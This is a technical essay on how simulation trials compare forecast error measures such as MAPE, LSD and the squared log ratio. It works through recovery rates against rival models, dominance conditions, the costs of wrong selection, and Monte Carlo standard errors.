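When the true value is 10 and the errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, the mean and median of the outcomes are both 10. The geometric mean is about 9.8, because taking logarithms stretches the low outcomes more than the high ones. The squared log ratio therefore favors forecasts slightly below the true value. LSD's correction of s²/2 raises its target to almost exactly 10.0.

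If each outcome yᵢ is written as 10(1 + xᵢ), with xᵢ small, then ln yᵢ is approximately ln 10 + xᵢ − xᵢ²/2, so the average log is too low by half the mean of the xᵢ². The variance s² is nearly equal to that mean, so adding s²/2 nearly cancels the shortfall in every sample, not only on average, and gives a value close to the logarithm of the sample average. LSD therefore picks nearly the same candidate as MSE when the noise is moderate. That makes it a strong measure here, because with normal additive errors of constant spread, the candidate with the lowest MSE is also the one that makes the data most probable.

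Tofallis recommends the log ratio when the error is multiplicative, meaning that the scatter grows in proportion to the outcome. The additive trial supports LSD when the scatter is constant. This is sensible advice for someone who wants the centre of the distribution in both cases, but the kind of error doesn't by itself determine which measure is best. The 2003 study also used multiplicative lognormal error, and the squared log ratio would have done badly in it.

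### The 2003 contest under two definitions of truth

When σ is 0.6, as in the 2003 study, and the true model gives the mean, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is e^(−1.5 × 0.36) = 0.583 times the true model. One of the low rivals is almost the same forecast, at 0.589 times the true model for every project size, so hardly any other rival would make selection by MAPE more likely to go wrong.

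A normal approximation suggests that, in samples of 30 projects, LSD would pick the true model over this rival about 99% of the time, compared with about 2% for MAPE.

MMER failed against the steeper rival for the same reason. Its target in that study is e^(0.5 × 0.36) = 1.197 times the true model, and that rival is on average 1.19 times the true model. SD, RSD and LSD did not have this bias because they target the mean, as the true model does. RSD still targets the mean because it divides the errors by project size rather than by the outcome.

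The squared log ratio has a different target, the geometric mean, which in this study is 0.835 times the true model. A rival with an exponent of 0.920 instead of 0.943 gives forecasts that are between 9% and 16% too low.

Let uᵢ be the true model's log error for project i, and let Lᵢ be the logarithm of the project's size. The rival's log error is uᵢ + 0.023Lᵢ, because its forecast is lower by 0.023Lᵢ on the log scale. The squared log ratio picks the rival when

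Σ(uᵢ + 0.023Lᵢ)² < Σuᵢ².

Multiplying out the left side and cancelling Σuᵢ² gives the condition

ΣuᵢLᵢ < −0.0115 × ΣLᵢ².

For 30 projects with sizes 50, 100, and so on up to 1,500, ΣLᵢ = 192.0 and ΣLᵢ² = 1,250. The right-hand side is −14.4. Each uᵢ is normal with mean −0.18 and standard deviation 0.6, so ΣuᵢLᵢ is also normal. Its mean is −0.18 × 192.0 = −34.6 and its standard deviation is 0.6 × √1,250 = 21.2. The probability that the squared log ratio picks the rival is therefore

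Φ((−14.4 + 34.6)/21.2) = Φ(0.95) = 83%.

The true model wins only 17% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. If the same curve were instead the geometric mean, as in Tofallis's trial, the uᵢ would have mean zero. The rival's chance of winning would drop to Φ(−0.68) = 25%, and the recovery rate would rise to 75%. No rule could average better than that with these two curves.

The table gives the calculated recovery rates for this low rival and for its mirror image, a steeper curve with an exponent of 0.966. The rates for LSD are slightly more approximate because they also allow for the uncertainty in s².

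| Measure | Definition of the true model | Against the low rival (0.920) | Against the high rival (0.966) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared log ratio | arithmetic mean | 17% | 99% |
| Squared log ratio | geometric mean | 75% | 75% |
| LSD | arithmetic mean | 73% | 73% |
| LSD | geometric mean | 98% | 19% |

All four rows use the same curves, noise level and sample size. Only the average size of the error changes, by a constant factor of 1.20. This change turns either measure from nearly the best possible into one that strongly favours low or high forecasts. If a researcher sets the arithmetic mean of the error to 1, LSD works and the squared log ratio doesn't. Setting the geometric mean to 1 instead reverses the result.

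So neither result is evidence that one of these measures is better in general. Tofallis's trial shows that the squared log ratio is good at finding a model of the geometric mean, and the 2003 study shows that LSD is reasonably good at finding a model of the arithmetic mean. MAPE did badly under both definitions of the true model because its target is below the geometric mean and further below the arithmetic mean.

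The definition of truth matters more as noise rises. The arithmetic mean is e^(σ²/2) times the geometric mean, so it is 0.5% higher at σ = 0.1, 8% higher at σ = 0.4 and 20% higher at σ = 0.6. If the rival models are 10% away from the true model, the first difference is harmless, the second is about as large as the gap between the models, and the third is twice as large.

### When the measures have to agree

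Some pairs of models rank the same way under every measure in a class. *Robust Forecast Comparison* (Jin, Corradi and Swanson, 2016) gives the exact condition for this when the measures depend only on the forecast error e = y − f. The class contains every loss function that is zero for a perfect forecast and never falls as the error moves further from zero in either direction. It includes MSE, MAE and asymmetric losses that penalize overestimates more than underestimates.

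Let F₁(x) be the probability that model 1's error is at most x, and define F₂(x) in the same way for model 2. Model 1 has an expected loss at least as low as model 2's under every such function if and only if

- F₁(x) ≥ F₂(x) for every x ≥ 0, and
- F₁(x) ≤ F₂(x) for every x < 0.

The first line means that model 1 is no more likely than model 2 to fall short of the outcome by more than any given amount. The second means the same for forecasts that are too high. The condition is a form of first-order stochastic dominance, a standard way of ordering whole distributions instead of their averages. Jin and colleagues also give a weaker condition, related to second-order dominance, that guarantees agreement only among convex losses. In a convex loss, such as MSE or MAE, each extra unit of error adds at least as much to the loss as the one before.

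None of the comparisons between constant forecasts can meet the first-order condition. If one forecast is 10 and the other is 8, the lower forecast is more likely to fall short by any given amount, and the higher one is more likely to overshoot. The 8 will score better under a loss that counts only overshooting, and the 10 will score better under one that counts only shortfalls. The same is true whenever one model always forecasts higher than the other, as with the steeper curve and the scaled-down rival in the 2003 study. Trials of this design can't produce a ranking that holds for every measure, however many samples they use.

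Agreement is possible if the rival is erratic instead of biased. Suppose the true model forecasts the median, with σ = 0.4, and the rival multiplies each of its forecasts by a separate random factor with a log-scale standard deviation of 0.3. The rival's log errors are then normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. The rival makes large log errors in both directions more often, so the true model meets the condition on the log scale.

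The condition carries over to log errors because several of the ratio measures are simple functions of r = ln(y/f). The squared log ratio is r², MAPE is |1 − e^(−r)| and MMER is |e^r − 1|, each summed or averaged over the cases. Like sMAPE, they are zero at r = 0 and rise on both sides, so they must all have a lower expected value for the true model. The true model's expected MAPE is 34%, against 43% for the rival, and its expected sMAPE is 31%, against 38%. LSD is an exception because it is zero at r = −s²/2, but it is also lower for the true model here. Given enough data, even MAPE would pass a recovery test against rivals of this kind.

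A different guarantee applies to measures that share a target. *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (2017) distinguishes stochastic dominance, which compares errors under a class of loss functions, from forecast dominance, which compares forecasts under the measures that are consistent for one target. Infinitely many measures besides MSE are consistent for the mean. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that checking them all is unnecessary, because each is a mixture of simple "elementary" scores, one for each threshold θ.

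The elementary score for the mean can be read as the loss from a purchase decision. A firm can pay θ for something that will turn out to be worth y, and it buys if the forecast is above θ. If it buys, its loss is proportional to θ − y, and if it doesn't, it loses nothing. One forecast dominates another if its expected loss is no higher at any price.

In Tofallis's trial at σ = 0.4, the mean outcome is 10.83. Forecasts of 8 and 10 lead to different decisions only at prices between 8 and 10, where buying is profitable on average. A firm that forecasts 10 buys at those prices and a firm that forecasts 8 doesn't, so 10 dominates 8 and every measure consistent for the mean ranks it higher. Neither 10 nor 11 dominates the other, because the forecast of 11 does better at prices from 10 to 10.83 and worse at prices from 10.83 to 11.

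Two measures with the same target can rank models differently when both models are wrong. QLIKE, a measure used for financial volatility, is the average of y/f − ln(y/f) − 1 and, like MSE, is consistent for the mean. With a mean outcome of 10.83, a forecast of 10 has a lower expected MSE than a forecast of 11.7 but a slightly higher expected QLIKE. Tyralis and Papacharalampous therefore stress that a forecaster should specify the measure as well as the target.

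A model that gives the correct mean for every case is in a stronger position. In *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, Krüger and Ziegel (2019) study forecasts that need no correction for bias, so the average outcome after any given forecast value equals that value. Among such forecasts, one dominates another if and only if it is more variable in convex order. The extra variability is useful because it reflects real differences between cases. If one forecaster uses everything another knows and more, and both report the correct mean given their information, the better-informed forecaster dominates. Krüger and Ziegel also show that a forecaster can dominate another without knowing everything the other knows. If an outcome is the sum of four independent and identically distributed parts, each with mean zero, a forecaster who knows two of the parts dominates one who knows only one of the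 other two.

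## Closely spaced rivals and rising noise

A measure's target explains whether it tends to err toward models that forecast too low or too high, but the number of errors also depends on the rival models. Tofallis tried the four rivals from the 2003 study and found that the measures rarely picked three of them. Such rivals make the test too easy. For example, one of the four forecasts 41% too low for projects of every size. At σ = 0.4, the squared log ratio would pick it over the true model in about one of every 7,000 samples of 30 projects.

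Tofallis therefore kept the true curve, effort = 20.7 × size^0.943, and added four rivals that differ only in the exponent (0.92, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.96). The test compared all five curves at once, on 10,000 simulated data sets of 30 projects at each noise level. As in the trial with constant forecasts, the error was multiplicative with a geometric mean of 1.

The five curves are very close together. For a project of 500 function points, the true model forecasts 7,260 hours and the other four forecast 6,290, 6,700, 7,580 and 8,070. At σ = 0.4, about two thirds of such projects would take between 4,870 and 10,830 hours, so all five forecasts fall well within the ordinary variation between projects of that size.

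The table shows how often each measure picked the true curve. The figures marked ≈ come from normal approximations, which are within two percentage points of Tofallis's results for the same measures at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.4.

| Measure | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared log ratio | 88% | 59% | 43% | 34% |
| sMAPE | 82% | ≈51% | ≈35% | 27% |
| LSD | 82% | ≈48% | ≈29% | 16% |
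| MAPE | 86% | ≈43% | ≈20% | 7% |

At the lowest noise level, MAPE ranks second, two percentage points behind the squared log ratio. At the highest, MAPE does much worse than the 20% expected from a random choice among five curves, and LSD is also below 20%. Part of the decline occurs because, above σ ≈ 0.21, both MAPE and LSD give a rival a better expected score than the true curve. But the squared log ratio gives the true curve the best expected score here, and its success rate still drops from 88% to 34%.

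### Where the percentages come from

The squared log ratio's rates follow from a short calculation. Let Lᵢ be the logarithm of project i's size, uᵢ its random error on the log scale, and d the amount by which a candidate's exponent differs from 0.943. The candidate's score is

Σ(uᵢ − dLᵢ)² = constant + ΣLᵢ² × (d − d̂)², where d̂ = ΣuᵢLᵢ / ΣLᵢ².

The constant is the same for every candidate, so the curve whose d is closest to d̂ scores best. The measure therefore picks the exponent nearest to 0.943 + d̂, which is the least-squares estimate from the sample when the exponent can take any value.

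That estimate is normal, with mean 0.943 and standard error σ/√ΣLᵢ². For 30 evenly spaced sizes from 50 to 1,500, √ΣLᵢ² is 35.4. The nearest rivals are 0.93 and 0.95, and the midpoints between them and the true exponent are 0.9365 and 0.9465. The true curve wins when the estimate falls between these midpoints, which means an error between −0.0065 and +0.0035. The recovery rate is therefore

Φ(0.0035 × 35.4/σ) − Φ(−0.0065 × 35.4/σ).

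| σ | Standard error of the exponent | Calculated rate | Tofallis's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0028 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.0057 | 61% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 0.0085 | 44% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 0.0113 | 34% | 34% |

At σ = 0.4 the standard error is larger than the width of the winning interval, 0.010. With 30 projects, no unbiased method could produce estimates within that interval very often.

### Any percentage is available

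The formula uses spacing and noise only through their ratio, so doubling both the noise and the distance to each neighbouring rival leaves the recovery rate unchanged. With σ fixed at 0.4 and the same sample size, the squared log ratio would have a recovery rate of 95% with neighbours at 0.899 and 0.987, but 11% with neighbours at 0.940 and 0.946. Its 34% recovery rate is therefore specific to these five curves.

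The formula omits the two outer rivals, 0.92 and 0.96, because an estimated exponent that is closer to 0.943 than to 0.93 and 0.95 is also closer to 0.943 than to anything beyond them. Tofallis could have removed both outer curves without changing the squared log ratio's recovery rate, but the rate expected from random choice would have risen from one in five to one in three. The 34% recovery rate is therefore well above chance with five candidates, but about what chance would give with three.

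This happens because the candidates are ordered along a single line by their exponents. Rivals that differ in other ways, such as the shape of the curve, can each add a new way for the true model to lose. Adding a rival between two existing ones narrows the winning interval.

The positions of the rival models can change which measure picks the true model most often. Among Tofallis's candidate models, the nearest rival above the true exponent is 0.007 away and the nearest below is 0.013 away. MAPE is biased low, toward the more distant rival, while LSD is biased high, toward the closer one. At σ = 0.1, MAPE's best-scoring exponent is about 0.9415, which happens to be the middle of the winning interval.

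If the field were reversed, with rivals at 0.926, 0.936, 0.956 and 0.966, the squared log ratio and sMAPE would keep their rates of 88% and 82%, because neither is biased toward high or low forecasts. LSD would rise from 82% to about 91% and rank first, while MAPE would fall from 86% to about 70%. MAPE's good result at low noise is therefore due in large part to where the rivals were placed. There is no reason to suspect that Tofallis arranged this, since the placement helped the measure he was criticising.

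A researcher who wanted a particular winner would have many ways to get one. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, invented a prediction method with no expected gain in performance and showed how easily questionable research practices could make it look better than well-established competitors. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) adds that simulation studies often produce many results, so selective reporting can easily favour one method. In a recovery trial, a researcher could try several sets of rivals and publish only the most flattering one. Publishing the rates for a range of spacings would be a good safeguard, and for the squared log ratio the formula makes this very little extra work.

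### The middle of the field

Heavy noise makes a measure favor the curves with the lowest and highest exponents, rather than pick each of the five curves 20% of the time. When the estimated exponent is very uncertain, it usually falls below or above all five exponents, and the measure then picks the curve at that end. For the squared log ratio, the rate of picking the true curve falls below 20% near σ = 0.7. At σ = 1, the measure picks the five curves, from lowest to highest exponent, in 26%, 15%, 14%, 12% and 34% of the samples. As σ grows further, the rates for the two end curves approach 50% each and those for the three inner curves approach zero.

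A rate below random choice therefore does not prove that a measure is biased if the true model is in the middle of the field. When the rate is well below one in five, the earlier warning sign, it is also necessary to check which rivals the measure picked instead. MAPE's 7% at σ = 0.4 clearly reflects bias because, by the same approximations as before, it picks the lowest curve, 0.92, in about two thirds of the samples.

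Conversely, a true model at the end of the range of candidates is easier to pick, because it has only one neighbouring rival. The next table keeps Tofallis's five curves and σ = 0.4, but treats each curve in turn as the true one. All the rates are calculated.

| True exponent | Squared log ratio | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 67% | 97% |
| 0.93 | 39% | 8% |
| 0.943 | 34% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 29% | 6% |
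| 0.96 | 67% | 10% |
| Average | 47% | 26% |

If the lowest curve had been the true model, MAPE would have looked almost perfect, for the same reason that it scored 1,000 out of 1,000 against the steeper rival in 2003, so the averages give a fairer comparison than any single row.

Psychologists who fit models to people's choices already run their tests this way. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend generating data from every candidate model in turn and recording which model fits each data set best. They call the resulting table of percentages a confusion matrix. Their example has five models of how people choose between two options that pay off at different rates. When they reduced the noise by raising the minimum of the parameters that make choices more consistent, the same models became much easier to tell apart. They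 conclude that the simulation should use parameter values that match those found in real data. It makes sense to match the spacing of rival forecasts to real data too.

Wilson and Collins also invert the table to give the probability that the winning model is true, which is what someone with real data wants to know. This probability can be far from the recovery rate. At the higher noise level, one model always won when it was true, but it also won so often when other models were true that a win meant only a 54% probability that it was true. Another won only 30% of the time when it was true, but when it won, the probability that it was true was 97%.

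If each curve in Tofallis's set is equally likely beforehand to be the true one, then when the squared log ratio picks 0.943 at σ = 0.4, the probability that 0.943 is the true curve is 35%. When it picks 0.92, the probability is 63%.

### Too far apart, too close together

Widely spaced rivals can hide serious differences between measures. At σ = 0.4 with Tofallis's closer spacing, the squared log ratio, sMAPE, LSD and MAPE pick the true curve in 34%, 27%, 16% and 7% of samples, respectively. If the only rivals had exponents of 0.843 and 1.043, the first three measures would pick it in nearly every sample and MAPE in more than 90%.

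Extremely close rivals also hide the differences between measures, because every measure then fails most of the time. The differences are clearest at an intermediate spacing, which can be calculated for two measures that share a target, such as the squared log ratio and sMAPE. With one rival at an equal distance on each side, the difference in recovery rate peaks at about 13 points, when the squared log ratio is right 74% of the time and sMAPE 62%. At σ = 0.4, this peak occurs with rivals at about 0.917 and 0.969, roughly two to four times as far away as Tofallis's nearest ones.

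Close rivals raise another problem, because the recovery rate counts every wrong pick as one failure, whether the winner was a bad model or a near-copy of the true one. For example, *Category-like representation of statistical regularities allows for stable distractor suppression* (2025), an experiment on how people learn to ignore distractions, simulated response times from several models and checked whether its fitting method could identify the source. The method identified Model 3 every time when there was very little noise, but 67% of the time when there was as much noise as real participants show.

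Most of the wrong picks were Model 6, which differs from Model 3 only in restarting its predictions at each block of trials. That mistake matters a great deal to a psychologist who wants to know whether learning carries over between blocks, but it would matter very little to someone who only wants to predict response times, since the two models make highly similar predictions.

### What a wrong choice costs

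Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1950s as ranking and selection, which means finding the best of several options from noisy samples. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, distinguish two ways of scoring a selection. The probability of correct selection counts only selections of the best option, as a recovery rate does. The expected opportunity cost is the average difference in value between the best option and the selected one, so a near miss adds little to it.

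The two can move in opposite directions. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, work through a simple case in which one option has a known value and the other's average value must be estimated from n observations with standard deviation σ. If the true gap between them is g, the expected loss is

g × Φ(−g√n/σ),

the size of the gap times the probability of choosing wrongly. When the gap is tiny, wrong choices are common but cheap. When it is large, they are expensive but almost never happen. The loss is greatest in between, where g√n/σ is about 0.75 and the choice is right 77% of the time.

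If g√n/σ is 0.1, the choice is right only 54% of the time, and if it is 2, the choice is right 98% of the time. The expected loss is about 0.046 × σ/√n in both cases, but someone who looked only at the percentage of correct choices would think the second case was far better.

In forecasting, the loss from picking the wrong curve may grow faster than the difference in exponents. If the loss is the increase in expected squared log error, it is proportional to the square of that difference, so picking a near-identical rival does even less harm than it would under a proportional loss. With a single rival, the expected value of this loss, counting correct picks as zero, is greatest at the spacing where the squared log ratio picks the true curve 88% of the time.

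The same calculation gives the error added by each mistake in Tofallis's trial. A curve whose exponent is off by d adds d² × 41.7 to the expected squared log error, where 41.7 is the average of Lᵢ². Choosing 0.95 instead of 0.943 adds 0.0020, and choosing 0.92 adds 0.0220. The true curve's own expected squared log error is σ², or 0.16 at σ = 0.4, so these mistakes raise it by 1.3% and 14%. The table below weights the added error from each possible mistake by how often the measure would lead to it. The recovery rates are Tofallis's, except in the last row, and the added errors are calculated.

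| Measure | Recovery, σ = 0.1 | Extra error, σ = 0.1 | Recovery, σ = 0.4 | Extra error, σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared log ratio | 88% | 3% | 34% | 3% |
| sMAPE | 82% | 6% | 27% | 4% |
| LSD | 82% | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| MAPE | 86% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Random choice | 20% | 86% | 20% | 5% |

The squared log ratio's recovery rate falls from 88% to 34% between the two noise levels, but its mistakes add about 4% to the expected squared error at both levels and at the two in between. The percentage stays steady because choosing among closely spaced exponents is almost the same as estimating the exponent by least squares. Estimating one coefficient adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error, which with 30 projects is 3.3% of σ² at any noise level. The fall in the recovery rate therefore mostly shows that the five curves have become hard to distinguish, which is also why it matters less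 which one the forecaster uses.

At σ = 0.1, MAPE's recovery rate is only two points below the squared log ratio's, but on this scale its mistakes add about twice as much error because more of them are picks of 0.93, the more distant neighbour. At σ = 0.4, its mistakes add twice as much error as picking a curve at random would. For a project of 500 function points, the curves that MAPE picks at this noise level are on average 11% away from the true forecast, compared with 5% for the squared log ratio. MAPE's poor recovery rate therefore reflects a real problem. LSD's 16% is much less alarming, since its mistakes add about as much error as sMAPE's.

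A trial should therefore report the average loss from wrong choices in an extra column beside the recovery rate. This requires no further simulation, because the researcher knows the true model and can compute how much worse each rival is.

However, someone has to choose the loss. The table above uses squared log error, the same scale as the squared log ratio. For a firm that budgets for the arithmetic mean, 0.96, which LSD often selects, would again be a good choice. A loss in money or hours, based on the decision the forecast serves, would be better than any of the competing measures.

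A researcher who can't settle on a loss could still decide which rivals are close enough to the true model to count as successes. Hong and colleagues trace this idea to Robert Bechhofer, who in 1954 introduced the "indifference zone", the smallest difference worth detecting. The probability of good selection counts any option inside that zone as a success. In Tofallis's trial at σ = 0.4, the squared log ratio picks the true curve 34% of the time. It picks either the true curve or the 0.95 curve, whose forecasts are 3% to 5% too high, about 57% of the time. Counting the 0.93 curve as well, whose forecasts are 5% to 9% too low, raises the rate to 80%. The corresponding rates for MAPE are about 10% and 30%.

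Hong and colleagues also warn that a procedure that reliably finds the best option when the others are much worse may fail to find a good one when several are nearly as good. Similarly, MAPE does well against the distant exponents of 0.843 and 1.043, but when the candidates are closely spaced, it usually selects neither the true curve nor either of its neighbours.

Another option is to report a set of models instead of a single winner. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) introduced a procedure for building a set that contains the best model with a chosen level of confidence. If the data are uninformative, the set stays large. In the paper's simulations, the set shrinks as the gaps between the models widen. It also shrinks when the models' losses are more strongly correlated, because luck then affects the models alike and cancels out of the comparison.

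At σ = 0.4, a 95% confidence interval for the exponent in Tofallis's trial would be about 0.044 wide, slightly wider than the range of the five candidate exponents, 0.92 to 0.96. A confidence set would usually keep most of the five curves, and a forecaster could choose among them on other grounds. But it wouldn't correct a measure with the wrong target. With MAPE and enough data, the set would narrow to the lowest curve.

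## How many simulated samples are needed, and how long each should be

MAPE would pick the lowest curve more often if each sample held more projects, because the sample size, n, affects a criterion's recovery rate. Simulating more samples of 30 projects increases the number of replications, R, which only makes the estimated rate more precise.

### The error in a recovery rate

In each simulated sample, a measure either picks the true model or doesn't, so the estimated recovery rate behaves like the share of heads in R tosses of a biased coin. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the estimate is

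√(p(1 − p)/R).

The Monte Carlo standard error measures how much the result would vary if the researcher reran the whole trial with different random numbers. The table gives it in percentage points.

| True recovery rate | R = 100 | R = 1,000 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

An estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the true rate. If the reported rate is 50%, the true rate is therefore likely between 47% and 53% with 1,000 replications, and between 49% and 51% with 10,000.

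The researcher decides on an acceptable standard error and solves the formula for R. Morris and colleagues calculate that a standard error of 0.5 percentage points requires 1,900 replications if the rate is 95% and 10,000 if it is 50%. Since nobody knows the rate beforehand, it is safest to assume the worst case, 50%.

Some questions can be answered using only part of the replications. *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation* describes a simulation in which a human study takes place only if an animal study succeeds. The researchers simulated 400,000 animal studies to ensure 10,000 human studies under the strictest criterion. Similarly, in a recovery trial, only the samples in which a measure picks a particular curve can be used to estimate how often that choice is right. With Tofallis's five curves, each equally likely to be true, and σ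 = 0.4, the squared log ratio picks 0.943 in about 1,900 of 10,000 samples. The probability that 0.943 is then the true curve is 35%, with a standard error of 1.1 points, compared with 0.5 if all 10,000 samples could be used.

The standard error formula also fails when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. MAPE picked the true model over the steeper rival in all 1,000 samples, so the formula would give a standard error of zero. But a measure with a true rate of 99.7% would pick the true model every time in about 5% of sets of 1,000 samples, so the result shows only that MAPE's rate is probably above 99.7%.

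Researchers seldom explain their choice of R. In their review of medical statistics, Morris and colleagues found that 500 and 1,000 were common values, and that only four of the 87 studies reporting a number gave a reason for it. In one of the four, the main reason was to limit computing time. That is a weak reason in the trials described so far, because the computer has no models to fit and can score 10,000 samples very quickly.

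1,000 replications are more than enough to detect large effects. A 7% recovery rate like MAPE's would have a standard error of 0.8 points, far too small to explain the gap from the 20% expected from random choice. Measures whose rates differ by only a few points are harder to rank.

### Measures scored on the same samples

In the 2003 study, RSD picked the true model over the steeper rival in 765 of 1,000 samples, LSD in 746 and SD in 734. Foss and colleagues called RSD and LSD slightly better than SD. Each count has a standard error of about 14. If RSD and SD had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 samples, the standard error of the difference would be 19, and RSD's lead of 31 would be only 1.6 standard errors.

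However, all three measures were applied to the same samples. High outcomes in a sample favour the steeper rival under every measure, so much of the luck cancels out when the measures are compared. Morris and colleagues recommend giving every method the same simulated data for this reason. Because the samples are shared, the standard errors of the separate counts are the wrong ones for comparing measures.

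McNemar's test is the usual method for paired results of this kind. It ignores the samples on which two measures are both right or both wrong. If only the first measure is right in b samples, and only the second in c samples, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

Two equally good measures should split their disagreements about evenly, and the statistic then exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of trials. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses this formula to compare two classifiers on the same examples, or a binomial calculation when they disagree on fewer than 20. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test and preferred the simple formula, or a "mid-p" binomial calculation, to the traditional exact test.

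The 2003 counts give b − c but not b + c. For RSD and SD, b − c is 31, so the statistic is 961/(b + c), which is above 3.84 if the two measures disagreed on fewer than about 250 samples. That number can be estimated from the generator. With 30 evenly spaced project sizes, the true model's lead over the rival under RSD has a correlation of 0.77 with its lead under SD. If both leads are roughly normal, the two measures should disagree on about 175 samples, with RSD picking the true model in 103 of them and SD in 72.

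The table gives the same estimate for each pair. The estimates involving LSD are rougher.

| Pair | Lead in 2003 | Disagreements must be below | Estimated disagreements | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSD over SD | 31 | 250 | 175 | 5.5 |
| RSD over LSD | 19 | 94 | 50 | 7.2 |
| LSD over SD | 12 | 38 | 170 | 0.8 |

RSD's lead over SD is therefore probably real, even though the separate standard errors suggest otherwise. RSD's smaller lead over LSD is probably real too, because those two measures agree on nearly every sample. LSD's lead over SD could easily be luck, although the direct calculation for this rival also put LSD about three points ahead. Foss and colleagues were therefore probably right about both measures, but their counts are good evidence only for RSD.

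Even when one criterion's lead over another is real, it may hold against only one rival curve. In the same calculation for the flatter curve, LSD leads RSD 770 to 745. More replications with the steeper curve would not have revealed this.

A researcher can plan R for a paired comparison too. If two measures disagree on a share q of the samples and one leads by δ, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the 5% level when

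R ≈ 7.85 × q / δ².

If two measures disagree on 17% of samples, detecting a three-point difference in their recovery rates takes about 1,500 replications, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 13,000. If they disagree on only 5%, detecting a one-point difference takes about 3,900. Researchers who publish recovery rates should also publish the number of samples on which each pair of measures disagrees, since readers can't work it out from the rates.

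### Longer samples

The effect of n is clearest in Tofallis's trial with constant forecasts, where the true value is 10 and the rivals are 8, 9, 11 and 12. The squared log ratio picks the true model when the geometric mean of the outcomes falls between 9.49 and 10.49, and the same kind of formula as for the five curves gives the probability of this. The MAPE rates below come from a normal approximation, which gives 12% where Tofallis's simulation gave 11%.

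| Outcomes per sample | Squared log ratio, σ = 0.2 | Squared log ratio, σ = 0.4 | MAPE, σ = 0.2 | MAPE, σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 83% | 51% | 59% | 12% |
| 120 | 99% | 83% | 70% | 1% |
| 480 | 100% | 99% | 86% | 0% |

The squared log ratio's 83% appears twice because quadrupling the number of outcomes has the same effect as halving the noise.

Longer samples help MAPE pick the true model only while σ is below about 0.23, where the forecast that minimises expected MAPE is still closer to the true model's 10 than to the rival's 9. Even at σ = 0.2 the improvement is slow, because the true model's expected MAPE is 16.2%, only slightly below the rival's 16.6%. At σ = 0.3, the recovery rate falls from 27% with 30 outcomes to 13% with 120 and 1% with 480.

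Running a trial at two or more sample sizes is a good way to find out why a measure does badly. If its recovery rate rises with n, the problem is noise, but if the rate falls toward zero, the measure has the wrong target for that true model. Raising σ alone doesn't distinguish these causes, because it lowers the rates of good and bad measures alike. Morris and colleagues give a similar warning about estimators. In their example, a biased but precise method has a smaller error than an unbiased one below 60 observations and a larger error above that, so a study at a single sample size could favour either method.

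The number of samples, R, should be large enough to give the required precision, but their length, n, should match the number of outcomes people have when they choose a model. At σ = 0.4, the squared log ratio needs about 250 outcomes to find the true constant 95% of the time. For monthly sales, that is more than 20 years of data, so a trial with n = 250 would describe a situation that few firms are ever in.

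These rates also assume independent errors, but monthly errors often resemble the previous month's. If the correlation between neighbouring log errors is 0.5, the squared log ratio performs only about as well with 30 outcomes as it would with 10 independent ones, and its recovery rate at σ = 0.4 drops from 51% to about 31%.

### Checking the published figures

Morris and colleagues advise including a method with known properties in a simulation, so that coding errors show up as wrong results. The squared log ratio can be that method, since its recovery rate among constant forecasts has an exact formula. The table compares the formula with the rates Tofallis reported, assuming samples of 30 outcomes.

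| σ | Exact rate for n = 30 | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 62% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 52% |

Whether the two-point gaps matter depends on R. With 1,000 replications, the standard errors are 1.2 points at σ = 0.2 and 1.5 points at σ = 0.3, so gaps of this size are ordinary. With 10,000, the number in the trial with five curves, the gaps would be at least three standard errors even after allowing for rounding. A slightly different sample size doesn't explain the gaps, because samples of 28 would give the reported 81% and 62% but would lower the rate at σ = 0.4 to 49%, further from the reported 52%. The gaps don't change Tofallis's conclusion, since the squared log ratio led MAPE by 41 points at σ = 0.4.

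*How to check a simulation study* recommends considering Monte Carlo error before looking for a mistake. In its example, a method that should be unbiased appears to have a bias of −0.094, but the Monte Carlo standard error is 0.049, so the result is compatible with no bias. The simulation had only 100 repetitions, and the paper suggests running about 1,000.

Readers can also check a table by adding up each row. A measure picks one candidate in each sample, so its percentages must total 100. Rounding five figures to whole percentages can move the total by at most two points, so a larger difference points to an error in the table or the code. The erratum to Tofallis's article corrects an equation that a production error had garbled in a proof, but does not change the simulation results.

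Against the steeper rival, the simulated 2003 counts for RSD, LSD, SD and MMER are all lower than the calculated ones, by between 6 and 24. The shared direction isn't strong evidence that the calculation is wrong, because the same 1,000 samples produced all four counts. If the outcomes in those samples happened to be slightly high, all four counts would fall together. The largest gap is 1.8 standard errors, so chance is a reasonable explanation, although the normal approximation may also contribute.

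### What the standard error leaves out

A Monte Carlo standard error measures only the variation from the random numbers. With 10,000 replications, the standard error of MAPE's recovery rate at σ = 0.1 is 0.3 percentage points, but reversing the spacing of Tofallis's five exponents would cut that rate from 86% to about 70%. Once a trial has about 1,000 replications per setting, extra computing is usually better used for more settings. Four noise levels, three sample sizes and three sets of rivals make 36 combinations, which take 36,000 samples at 1,000 replications each. That is fewer than the 40,000 Tofallis used for one set of curves at four noise levels.

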